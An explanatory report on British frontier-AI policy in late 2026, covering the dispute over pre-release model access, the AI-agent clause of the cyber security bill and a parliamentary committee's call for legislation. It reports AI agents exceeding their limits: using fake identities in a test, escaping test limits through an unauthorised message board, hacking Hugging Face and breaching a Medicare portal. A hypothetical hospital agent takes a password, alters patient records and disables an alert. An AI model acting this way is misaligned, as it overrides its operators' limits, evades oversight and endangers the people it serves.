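Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute relying on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* also included the view of Preston Byrne, a lawyer who blamed Britain's rules on online speech and suggested that the country might see American software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship". The article gave the government's defence that the Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only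 days before, and that one missed model might reflect a single decision rather than a policy. It suggested that Anthropic's next launch would show whether it was a policy.

On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a second model within a month and that the Institute would not get OpenAI's new model either.

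### Why access stopped and how it resumed

Anthropic gave no reason when the story broke. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that the company had not connected its decision with the July test, in which the Institute caught Mythos 5 using fake identities. A wish to punish the Institute for embarrassing it, though easy to suspect, would not explain why OpenAI's model was in doubt a fortnight later. It also fits poorly with Anthropic's own reasons for wanting the July failure understood.

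The American government was the more likely cause of the interruption. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, wrote on 18 September that the Institute had always depended on the goodwill of American companies and that officials now suspected it also depended on Washington's. When access resumed in October, Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, attributed the interruption to "a White House hold".

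American policy had been moving in this direction since early June, when the White House published an executive order on advanced AI. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, the order envisages developers "voluntarily" showing certain models to the US government before any other "trusted partner". A classified threshold determines which models it covers. A company that follows this procedure can still show its model to the Institute, but only after the Americans have finished. If the company launches the model soon afterwards, the Institute may have no time to test it.

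The order can't be the whole explanation, because the Institute was still testing GPT-6 Astra in early September, three months after it came out. Either Washington became stricter during September or it treated the two companies differently at first. The Institute's own difficulties may also have contributed, because it had not resumed its most dangerous cyber tests since the July incident and so could not have given Mythos 5.1 its full set of tests anyway.

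The American claim to go first was already implicit in the text agreed at Bletchley Park. This mattered little for almost three years, because American companies were willing to show their models to both governments. In September 2026 it became clear that Britain's access needed a foreign government's consent as well as the developer's.

The short bill would not necessarily have prevented all this. It would have given Anthropic a legal duty to cooperate, which ministers could have enforced. But if the White House had told the company to wait, Anthropic would have had to disobey one of the two governments, probably the British one. The law's effect would also have depended heavily on how it defined release, since a duty that applied only to public launches would not have covered a model for selected partners. The law would have been more useful against a company whose only objection was that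 testing was inconvenient.

British officials regained the access by negotiating. On 12 October the government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the Institute's scientists were "now conducting rigorous evaluations" of the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". It did not name the models or explain what the parties had agreed to. The arrangement was still in place on 3 December, when the Foreign Office told an MP that the Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (Reed and Elmore, *USA*, 2026).

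On 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White, told Byrne that the company greatly valued its work with the Institute and hoped to continue it. White was answering questions about a different matter in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026) and did not mention the dispute over access.

Mythos 5.1 reached Anthropic's partners during the few weeks when access stopped. This weakens the case for seeing the episode as a success for voluntary cooperation, although access resumed without a law.

 

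On 23 October, Taylor (2026) wrote in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the Institute was on "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. A law might make companies less willing to confide in the AI Security Institute, as the Tony Blair Institute had warned in 2024.

### Agents, resignations and new demands for a law

The access dispute coincided with a series of incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July several OpenAI agents got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. In a letter to Narayan about the July incident on 4 September, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked which reporting requirements applied to such incidents and how confident the government was in the companies'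 own testing. She also asked whether ministers still thought voluntary commitments were enough or were considering "additional statutory requirements".

In the letter, Onwurah also raised a concern about Matt Clifford, who had negotiated the Bletchley arrangements for Sunak and written Labour's AI plan. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic but intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She did not suggest in the letter that Clifford had done anything improper. But a voluntary system relies on trust between officials and companies, and the public finds it harder to share that trust when the same people move between government and industry.

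In September the Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June. Reports then emerged of agents attacking government websites in the United States and Canada (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). The three-month delay in Australia was a strong argument for compulsory incident reporting, but a weaker one for pre-release testing, because an agent can misbehave while its developer is still training or testing it.

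On 7 September researchers and politicians met in Parliament to ask for AI-specific regulation. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*, reported that they wanted licences for advanced AI, safeguards in the government's cyber security bill and a statutory footing for the Institute. The statutory footing had been Labour policy in 2024, but licensing went further than anything Kyle had proposed.

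The same week, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. It would ban the development of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. According to UnHerd (2026), Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned a day later and said that people building the technology thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His resignation brought the subject to many more people than parliamentary hearings had. Dacombe thought the concern legitimate but misdirected, and argued that Britain would do better to use its soft power than to attempt bans.

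Some of the pressure came from AI developers. OpenAI called for British legislation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies in September to "pace the frontier". A leading company may support regulation partly because it can afford to comply more easily than its rivals. Even so, ministers could no longer assume that every large developer would oppose a bill.

Byrne wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later, denying that he had sent cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject and enclosing an article he had written for the Times. He said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which neither promised a law nor ruled one out.

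### Has Britain already banned superintelligence?

Narayan was less guarded at Labour's conference in Liverpool at the end of September. He told a Politico event that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". According to Breese, his reasons were that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" of the usual kind.

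John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or has licensed. If it copies protected work without permission, the copyright owners can sue, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime. Buyers thought Narayan was, in practice, describing how difficult and expensive it is to license enough data.

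The courts have hardly tested even this obstacle. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty first alleged that Stability had infringed its copyright by training on its pictures, but dropped that claim after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in Britain.

The Getty case also shows the larger weakness in Narayan's argument, which is that companies can train their models abroad and offer them to British customers. Most frontier AI reaches the country this way. Copyright law also applies regardless of what a model can do, so an author could sue over a harmless system, but the law would not prevent someone from building a dangerous one from licensed text.

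The government was trying to end the shortage of data centres, which was a practical limit rather than a legal ban. In July Kendall had defended plans for new data centres across the country and a £500 million fund to back British AI companies, including developers of new foundation models. Mian had mentioned £60 million for two groups of universities to develop British models. If Narayan was right about the law, the government was funding work in a field where it considered the most advanced work illegal.

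His remark about not legislating for its own sake was more reasonable. Sobel's bill, for example, would need a definition of superintelligence that a court could apply before anyone had built it. But that difficulty is no argument against a duty to submit existing models for testing, since the Institute was already testing them by agreement.

### The speech of 12 October

Two weeks later Narayan gave a more careful account of the government's policy at Imperial College London. He began with the factory inspectors whom the government first appointed in 1833. He said earlier laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Protecting people, he concluded, "means more than simply passing new laws". He was arguing for the Institute, which has more than a hundred technical experts.

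The comparison is apt, but it also weakens his argument. The Factory Act of 1833 gave the first inspectors the right to enter a mill without the owner's consent. The Institute had the expertise that the early factory laws lacked, but no Act gave it a similar right.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not say what would make a law necessary. He also told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. Sixteen companies had promised much the same at Seoul in 2024, and in 2026 they still decided for themselves whether their controls were adequate.

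He expected trouble. An attack like the one in Australia was "likely, if not inevitable" in Britain, he said, as Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, reported. Most of the measures that the Cabinet Office announced with the speech were meant to prepare the country for it:

- The government would make wider use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in its own computer systems, after two pilots had helped to identify and fix more than 1,000.
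- It would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including loss of control.
- It would look at how organisations could identify and report near misses as well as serious incidents.
- The Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.
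- It would support "AI verification", methods of checking whether a company's claims about how it built and tested a system are true.

Only the first of these measures extended something that already worked. Ministers promised to explore, examine or support the rest, and left the details for later. Near-miss reporting could be valuable, because aviation and other industries have learned much from accidents that almost happened. But none of the measures would require a developer to show the Institute a model before release, even though the September dispute had just exposed that gap.

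The speech was consistent with what Narayan had said in Liverpool, where he urged countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*). There is a sound argument for this approach, because Britain cannot control what American or Chinese companies build and, as Narayan pointed out, anyone can obtain openly distributed models. Better defences help whatever the source of the danger, though they are less useful against a flaw that only the developer can fix. Narayan looked to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies for international rules. Burnham wanted to use the presidency to develop a "new global code" for AI. The Institute would contribute technical standards.

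On 24 October, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million more in public funding and company commitments for using AI against biological threats. The same day, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out a wider package to spread AI across the country, help British companies grow and protect the public.

Byrne's committee had its meeting with the Institute on 13 October, the day after Narayan's speech. It first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally the Institute and senior officials. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) announced a long-term inquiry, which would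 begin by comparing the evidence with the changes ministers were considering to the cyber security bill.

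## The AI agent clause in the cyber security bill, October and November 2026

On 19 October, a week after Narayan said the government would look at changing its cyber security bill, ministers tabled a new clause about AI agents. It covers what happens after an agent has escaped its operator's control and compromised a computer system. It would not require developers to submit models for testing before release.

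### Why ministers used this bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill updates regulations from 2018, which require organisations that run essential services to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. In a speech reproduced by Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords that these rules apply to energy, health, transport, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some digital services. The minister called their scope "precise" and said the government regulated "only where we must". *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a guide by the law firm Travers Smith, lists the organisations the bill would add: data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and "critical suppliers" designated individually by regulators.

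This bill was also nearly finished. Ministers had introduced it in November 2025, and a government motion carried it over when the parliamentary session ended in April, as Osborne Clarke reported. MPs completed their stages on 16 June and a Lords committee went through the text on 1 and 3 September, according to UK Parliament's page for the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. A separate AI bill would have had to start from the beginning and compete for parliamentary time.

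An agent that breaks into a hospital's records is a cyber security problem, so an amendment about such agents was relevant to the bill. A duty to test whether new models could help someone make a biological weapon would have been much harder to fit in, so the choice of bill probably limited what ministers could add.

Opposition and backbench politicians had been trying to put AI into the bill for months. In February, Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman, moved an amendment that would have required an organisation's incident reports to state whether a machine-learning system had failed in a way new to its industry, even if someone had prevented the harm (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). This was a form of near-miss reporting, and eight months later Narayan promised to look at such reporting.

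The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a much stronger measure for the bill's report stage in the Commons. *Alex Sobel's amendment* would have allowed regulations giving ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. When the Lords first debated the bill, on 14 July, critics said it had an "AI-shaped hole", Howse (2026) reported in *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*. In September Lord Clement-Jones proposed giving the Institute powers of inspection and enforcement, in an amendment listed in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026). His proposal came closer than the government's clause to the statutory footing Labour had promised in 2024.

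### What would trigger the new powers

The clause applies only when a computer system has already been compromised and the compromise may be due to a loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. It would not cover a laboratory result showing that an unreleased model might escape, or a chatbot that helps a criminal by doing what the criminal asks.

The word "may" widens the trigger considerably because it lets the authorities act on suspicion. In the first hours after an intrusion, investigators often cannot tell whether an agent acted on its own, an attacker took it over or an employee gave it careless instructions. If the authorities had to prove loss of control before using their powers, they might not be able to get the evidence they needed. The wider trigger also means that some of the incidents they investigate will turn out to have ordinary causes.

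Narayan (2026) had told Parliament on 7 September, in *Artificial intelligence update*, what kind of event he had in mind. In each of the summer's incidents, he said, people gave an agent a task, usually with some rules, and left it to work for hours or days, and the agent then did things they had not anticipated. He expected the problem to grow, citing the Institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

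The clause leaves the definitions to ministers, and those definitions will decide much of its effect. Suppose an office gives an agent a password for one system, and the agent finds that it also opens a second system, which its instructions didn't mention. One minister might call this a loss of control and another might call it poor instructions. Defining an agent is similarly difficult. A broad definition could include the simple programs that companies have used for decades to move files, while a narrow one might miss a design that becomes common next year.

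Secondary legislation lets ministers update such definitions as the technology changes, but it meant MPs and peers were voting on powers without knowing which systems or incidents they would cover.

### Inspection, testing and penalties

Ministers said the amendment would help them understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) wrote in UnHerd's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment could allow the government to inspect AI companies, test their platforms, require developers to test their own models, and impose sanctions on companies that did not comply.

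The rest of the bill already included similar provisions. The House of Commons' *Explanatory Notes* (2025), the official guide to the bill as introduced, covers powers to require information, financial penalties, enforcement and appeals. In that version, the most serious breaches could cost an organisation £17 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. That percentage would be a large sum even for a big American technology company, but whether an AI developer would face it depends on the regulations.

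After the bill passed, ministers would still have to consult, write the regulations and get Parliament to approve them before any of the new AI powers took effect. Even if the bill became law in December, any organisation seems unlikely to face a duty under the AI clause before 2027.

If the regulations follow, they could let the government penalise a company that refuses to cooperate over a dangerous AI system, a power the Institute has never had. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September without showing it to the Institute, ministers could only negotiate. The clause would not have helped them, because no British system had been compromised.

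### Whether the clause reaches foreign AI companies

Five days after the government tabled the clause, Smith wrote that it would let ministers regulate AI companies "located anywhere in the world". The government says in its factsheet on the resilience of agentic AI that the clause is not a general framework for regulating AI. The Register, a technology news site, reported that the clause does not automatically cover companies that build models.

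Smith argued that if an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier, even if the product is built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Ministers had created the critical supplier category for a different purpose. In a Commons committee in February, when an MP asked about small technology companies, Narayan conceded that size was an imperfect guide to risk and said the critical supplier provisions could bring smaller providers into scope (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate*, 2026). The standard example of a critical supplier is Synnovis, which processed blood tests for London hospitals. When criminals disabled its computers in 2024, the hospitals had to postpone thousands of appointments.

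Under the bill as introduced, a regulator can designate a company only if it directly supplies an organisation that the rules already cover and relies on computer systems to do so. An incident in those systems must also be capable of disrupting an essential or digital service badly enough to affect the economy or everyday life. A company does not meet these conditions simply by having a powerful or popular product.

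A large American developer could meet this test if, for example, many hospitals or power companies came to depend on its servers. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, would be harder to designate. It may have no dealings with a hospital that uses the model, and the hospital can keep running its copy if the developer's computers fail. The test is also better suited to suppliers whose systems break down than to those whose models run normally but behave badly.

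The clause is narrower than Smith's opening claim but could reach further than the factsheet suggests. A foreign company would not take on duties just by building a frontier model or selling it in Britain. It could take them on if its model became important enough to an essential service, a regulator designated the company, and ministers had written regulations that applied to it. The factsheet is good evidence of what this government intends, but it would not bind a later minister who wanted to use the powers more widely.

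Smith also worried that more regulation would slow Britain's access to foreign models. She said that someone had just used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and that British defenders need the same tools as soon as attackers get them. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union.

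Those figures are weak evidence against this clause. Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must have caused the British delays. A power that applies after an incident also gives a developer little reason to postpone a launch. However, a developer might refuse to sell to hospitals or energy companies to avoid designation, and ministers would need to consider that risk when they write the regulations.

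### An agent escapes in a hospital

Suppose an NHS trust buys an agent from a British software company to manage its beds. The agent runs on an American developer's model. Managers tell it to free up beds faster. One night it finds an administrator's password in an old email, uses it to get into the patient records and marks several people as ready to go home. It also switches off an alert that would have warned the IT team. A nurse notices the mistake in the morning, before any of them leaves.

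The table assumes that the bill has become law, that its reporting rules are in force and that ministers have made regulations under the AI clause. The last column shows what the short bill would have required if Parliament had passed it.

| | The bill's general rules | The AI agent clause | The short bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NHS trust | It notifies its regulator within 24 hours and sends a fuller report within 72 | It may have to help establish how the agent escaped and prevent a repeat | No duty |
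| The British software company | If it counts as a managed service provider, it reports too and warns affected customers | It may face an inspection or have to test its product | No duty, unless it builds frontier models itself |
| The American developer | No duty unless a regulator has designated it | It may face inspection, testing and penalties if the regulations cover it | It must give the Institute access to the model before launch |

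The general rules would be useful here even without the AI clause. They would extend reporting to significant incidents that affect a system's security without immediately disrupting a service, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The nurse's catching the problem in time would not by itself excuse the trust from reporting it. The National Cyber Security Centre would also receive the notifications. If the software company had sold the same agent to 40 other hospitals, it would have to identify the customers likely to have been affected and keep them informed. However, the hospitals that most need a warning, those whose agents had not yet misbehaved, might not count as affected.

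The AI clause could add an investigation of the agent itself. The trust can report that someone used an administrator's password at 2 a.m., but it probably cannot explain why the agent looked for one. The software company may not know either, because it did not train the model. An investigator would want the developer's records and perhaps repeat tests. It is uncertain whether the investigator could demand them, because the regulations do not exist and one trust's bed management is unlikely to make the developer a critical supplier. The case for designating the developer would be much stronger if hundreds of hospitals used the same model for urgent work.

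The short bill would have applied months earlier, when the developer was preparing to launch the model. The Institute's testers might have found that the model tended to search for passwords when a task became difficult, and the developer could have fixed the fault. But the testers would not have known about the old email or the access the trust gave the agent, and even a model that did well in their tests might have failed in this hospital.

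The two measures would therefore have complemented each other. Narayan (2026) had argued in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, his statement to Parliament on 12 October, that Britain could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own technology. The clause would apply this principle to some incidents in essential services. The government still relied on the companies to give it access to models before release. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for access to models among ten gaps in British law.

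### How closely Parliament examined it

Smith also objected to how late the clause arrived. The government had tabled it for the last stage at which peers could make substantial changes, and she expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance for either House to examine it.

Parliament had somewhat more time: the Lords debated the bill on 26 October and 2 November, and the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. But the clause came too late for the stages at which Parliament usually studies a bill most closely. Microsoft, the campaign group PauseAI UK and dozens of others sent written evidence to the Commons committee in February, when the bill had no AI clause. Two Lords committees that check bills for constitutional problems and excessive ministerial powers had already reported in July.

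The government could fairly reply that the most serious incidents became public only during the summer, and that waiting for another bill would have meant a long delay. These are good reasons for acting in October but less convincing ones for not starting sooner, since Spencer had raised failures of autonomous systems in February and ministers could have acted at the Lords committee stage in September.

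The government's main answer to the complaint about scrutiny is that the detail will come later, with a consultation and a vote in Parliament before any of it takes effect. This is a safeguard, since companies and hospitals will be able to object to an actual text. It is still weaker than the scrutiny of a bill, because MPs and peers very rarely reject regulations and normally cannot amend them, for example to narrow the definition of an agent while keeping the reporting rules.

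Peers already had doubts about how the bill treated Parliament. One provision would let ministers use regulations to change the consultation and scrutiny required for a code of practice. In September, Clement-Jones proposed removing that provision, as the Lords committee on ministers' powers had recommended. His amendment was about codes of practice and came before the AI clause, but it shows why some peers might not be satisfied with a promise of later scrutiny.

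The two Houses had still not agreed on the whole text when the Commons returned the bill after its debate on 24 November. Business Quarter reported that the Lords would consider the Commons' amendments on 7 December. The bill therefore had not received royal assent by 6 December, so the AI clause was not yet law.

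## Parliament's case for a law and the government's refusal, November and December 2026

While the cyber security bill was waiting to return to the Commons, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for new law and set out what it thought British law still lacked. It published its report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November 2026, five weeks after questioning four AI companies and the Institute. Seven of the committee's eleven members were from the governing Labour Party, two were Conservatives and two were Liberal Democrats. Speaking on the BBC on 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected the call for new law.

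The committee's argument was partly economic. Using estimates from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, it calculated that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. It argued that people and businesses would not adopt AI they didn't trust, and that AI agents had damaged that trust by escaping from tests and getting into government systems. The argument is plausible, but the committee did not calculate how much of the £38 billion depends on regulation.

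### The ten gaps

The committee called the Institute's work "invaluable". It also said that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the company and the government disagreed about safety. It identified ten gaps in British law and recommended filling all of them.

One gap is the lack of any statutory power to obtain a model. Labour's short bill would have closed it by making the companies' testing agreements binding. Ministers said nothing to suggest that the bill would have dealt with the other nine gaps.

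With access alone, the Institute can test a finished model, but it can't check how the company trained it or how well the company guards the weights. The committee therefore listed the lack of independent verification of safety claims as a separate gap. It also objected that no law requires developers to produce evidence of safety before release. Such a duty would shift the burden of proof from government testers, who have to find faults under a duty of access, to the developer, who would have to show that it had looked for them.

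Testing before release can also come too late, as the Hugging Face incident had shown, because developers use their newest models internally before customers see them. The committee wanted controls on training, internal use and containment. A British law would be weakest in these areas because most of this work happens in American data centres, which British inspectors cannot enter. Parliament could require companies to disclose information about the work before selling the finished model in Britain, but a company could comply and still have an accident abroad.

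Mandatory incident reporting would be easier to bring in. Even the cyber security bill would not normally require a developer to tell anyone in Britain that an agent had escaped from its laboratory, although the same model might be about to go on sale there.

The committee also found that the government lacked powers to restrict or halt the deployment of a dangerous model. If a model runs on the developer's servers, an order to stop could work even after launch, because the company can cut off its British customers. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can keep a copy, so the order would have to come before release. The committee wanted stronger safeguards for what it called "irreversible release", and noted that Chinese developers were publishing the weights of more and more of their models. A Chinese company with no British customers would have little reason to obey a British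 order, but Parliament could still put duties on businesses that host or sell its models in Britain.

The remaining gaps concern definitions, compensation and whistleblowers. No law defines which harms from frontier AI are acceptable or how much risk is too much. Victims may struggle to find anyone liable, a problem ministers illustrated in 2024 with the biased recruitment tool. The committee also believes that employees who warn of dangers have too little protection. British law protects workers who disclose a breach of a legal obligation, but breaking a voluntary promise is not such a breach. An employee who reported one would have to rely on other grounds, such as a danger to health or safety.

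Ministers could fill some of these gaps faster than others. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records that in April Alison Griffiths, a Conservative member of the committee, asked the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall how to decide what companies may release. Hall, who co-wrote an earlier review of AI for the government, replied that nobody knew yet because the science was still developing. She still called the existing situation "a wild west" and compared it to "running an experiment that we cannot undo". Her answer is a good reason for caution about a power to halt releases, because officials would need a standard to apply. But it is no obstacle to a duty to give access or report incidents, since both would produce evidence for such a standard.

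The committee thought that filling gaps one by one would not be enough, so it also proposed a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, new criminal offences for misusing models and an international convention. The general duty would be the most far-reaching of these within the UK. British employers already owe their workers a similar duty, which covers dangers that no regulation lists. Such a duty on AI developers would go out of date more slowly than a list of required tests, but companies would find it harder to know whether they had complied.

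In September, another cross-party committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had asked for legislation in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee of six MPs and six peers, chaired by Alex Sobel, wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" and regulation of the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Its 20 recommendations included duties of due diligence on developers and on organisations that use their systems (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions, so its proposals would partly cover the subject Kyle had removed from the Institute's remit.

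### Burnham's four principles

Governments normally have two months to answer a committee, which gave ministers until mid-January 2027 to reply to *Guardrails for growth*. Burnham responded informally on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the Commons committees. In the transcript that Byrne published, Burnham sets out four principles:

- people must keep control of AI at every level, and be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene;
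- developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents rapidly;
- independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage those risks;
- AI should do good, which includes keeping powerful models in the hands of "good actors".

Byrne told him that the principles echoed the committee's report, and they overlap with what it said about incident reporting, verification and control. But Burnham meant to apply them differently, calling them the start of a conversation about "global guardrails". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) likewise called on nations to rally behind human control of AI.

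Burnham said organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The increase may partly reflect better detection or more willingness to report. He also said he had spoken directly to leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought "intervention is needed".

Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the principles in practice, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. That case is a fair test of voluntary verification. Anthropic had given the evaluator access, which many companies would not have done, but it also made the final decision about what the public could read. A law could give that decision to a regulator or a court.

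### The MI6 chief and the business secretary

On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, spoke at the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference in Qatar. She called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). She wanted this to become an established requirement that also covered open-weight models, and compared it with safety assessment in aviation and medicine.

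Metreweli contrasted the Institute's budget of £80 million a year with the more than £2 trillion that the world spends on AI annually, which is about 25,000 times as much. Most of the larger sum pays for chips and buildings, so it's not a fair measure of how much testing the world needs. But on its current budget, the Institute might not be able to test every important model on time if the law required it.

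Reynolds gave his interview the next morning on *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, said on the same programme that AI training should pause. Constantin (2026) reports in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* that Reynolds rejected a law to slow or regulate frontier AI and also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. He said Britain might take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". He also said the AI race was largely between the United States and China, and that having rules but nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

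He acknowledged that the public wanted action, but said a law on frontier AI was "not something any one country could pass" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

Metreweli wanted testing before release to be normal practice, and Reynolds objected to making it compulsory. Those positions do not quite contradict each other. But her own comparisons were with aviation and medicine, where the law requires such assessments and a manufacturer that skips them cannot sell the product.

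Reynolds's opinion also mattered more than that of most ministers, because Narayan would have needed his agreement to a frontier AI bill.

### What one country can regulate

Reynolds was answering two proposals. One was a law to slow the development of frontier AI, which Britain cannot do alone. The committee accepted this limit too, and wrote that most of the leading models came from American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction. Those firms would continue training models even if Parliament banned it.

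The other proposal was a duty to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain. Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold there, as Constantin reported. He was right about the law, just as a Japanese car maker must meet British safety rules for cars it sells in Britain, although Parliament has no authority over the factory. The Online Safety Act, which Ofcom used against Grok, rests on the same principle.

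A foreign developer can therefore either obey the law or leave the British market. Reynolds's argument depends on how many would leave, and he gave no evidence on this in the remarks the press reported.

### Whether developers would leave

The best figures are still from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which puts the share of releases delayed or withheld at 7% in Britain and 11% in the European Union. Both percentages combine short delays with permanent refusals and give minor updates the same weight as major new models.

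The two figures still give a rough idea of scale. Britain had no frontier AI law, while the European Union had its AI Act and other rules for large technology companies that did not apply in Britain. If those extra European rules explained the whole difference between the figures, they would have delayed or blocked four more releases in every 100 than British conditions did. A short British law would contain much less than the European rules, so on this evidence alone it should have a smaller effect.

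Individual cases suggest that companies care a great deal about how regulators apply a law. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep its next multimodal model, one that handles images as well as text, out of the European Union. It told Axios the reason was uncertainty about using Europeans' data for training, not the AI Act. Yet it planned to release the model in Britain, where data protection law was almost the same, because it found British regulators more predictable. This supports Kyle's July 2024 argument that a clear law could reassure developers. It is also a reason to avoid a vague law, such as an Act that leaves every important detail to later regulations.

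Britain has also had to wait for an AI product without having passed any AI law. OpenAI launched Sora, its video generator, in December 2024 but did not offer it in Britain or the European Union until the end of February 2025. A duty to test frontier models can't have caused the delay, because neither Britain nor the EU had one.

Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The AI Act allows the European Commission to demand access to a model, fine its developer and, in the worst cases, have the model withdrawn. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that explains how to comply, and continued to sell their models in Europe. Meta refused to sign. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety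 frameworks and report critical incidents. The companies kept selling there too, but this is weaker evidence that such rules don't drive companies away, because most of them are based in the state and could hardly leave.

Reynolds could answer that neither law requires developers to show every new model to government testers before launch, so a British testing duty would be stricter on that point. Britain is also a much smaller market, with an economy about a fifth the size of the European Union's, so a company might accept conditions from the EU that it would refuse from Britain. This is a serious objection to copying the European rules in full, but a weaker one to a duty to do what leading developers were already doing for the Institute, because that would require little extra from them.

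The American government is a bigger risk. If it told a company to wait before showing a model to Britain, as it apparently did in September, a British ban on selling untested models would force the company to launch later in Britain or break one country's rules. The Trump administration might also treat the law as an attack on American business and retaliate over trade. Ministers have good reason to take these risks seriously because Britain relies on American models.

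The Institute could cause delays as well. If the law banned release until testing was complete, a shortage of testers would delay a model even when its developer had met every requirement. Parliament could limit this by giving the Institute a fixed period, such as three weeks, after which the company could launch. It could also suspend the deadline for submitting a model while an American order prevented the company from sharing it. Britain would then sometimes get a model before the Institute had tested it, but that already happens under the voluntary arrangement.

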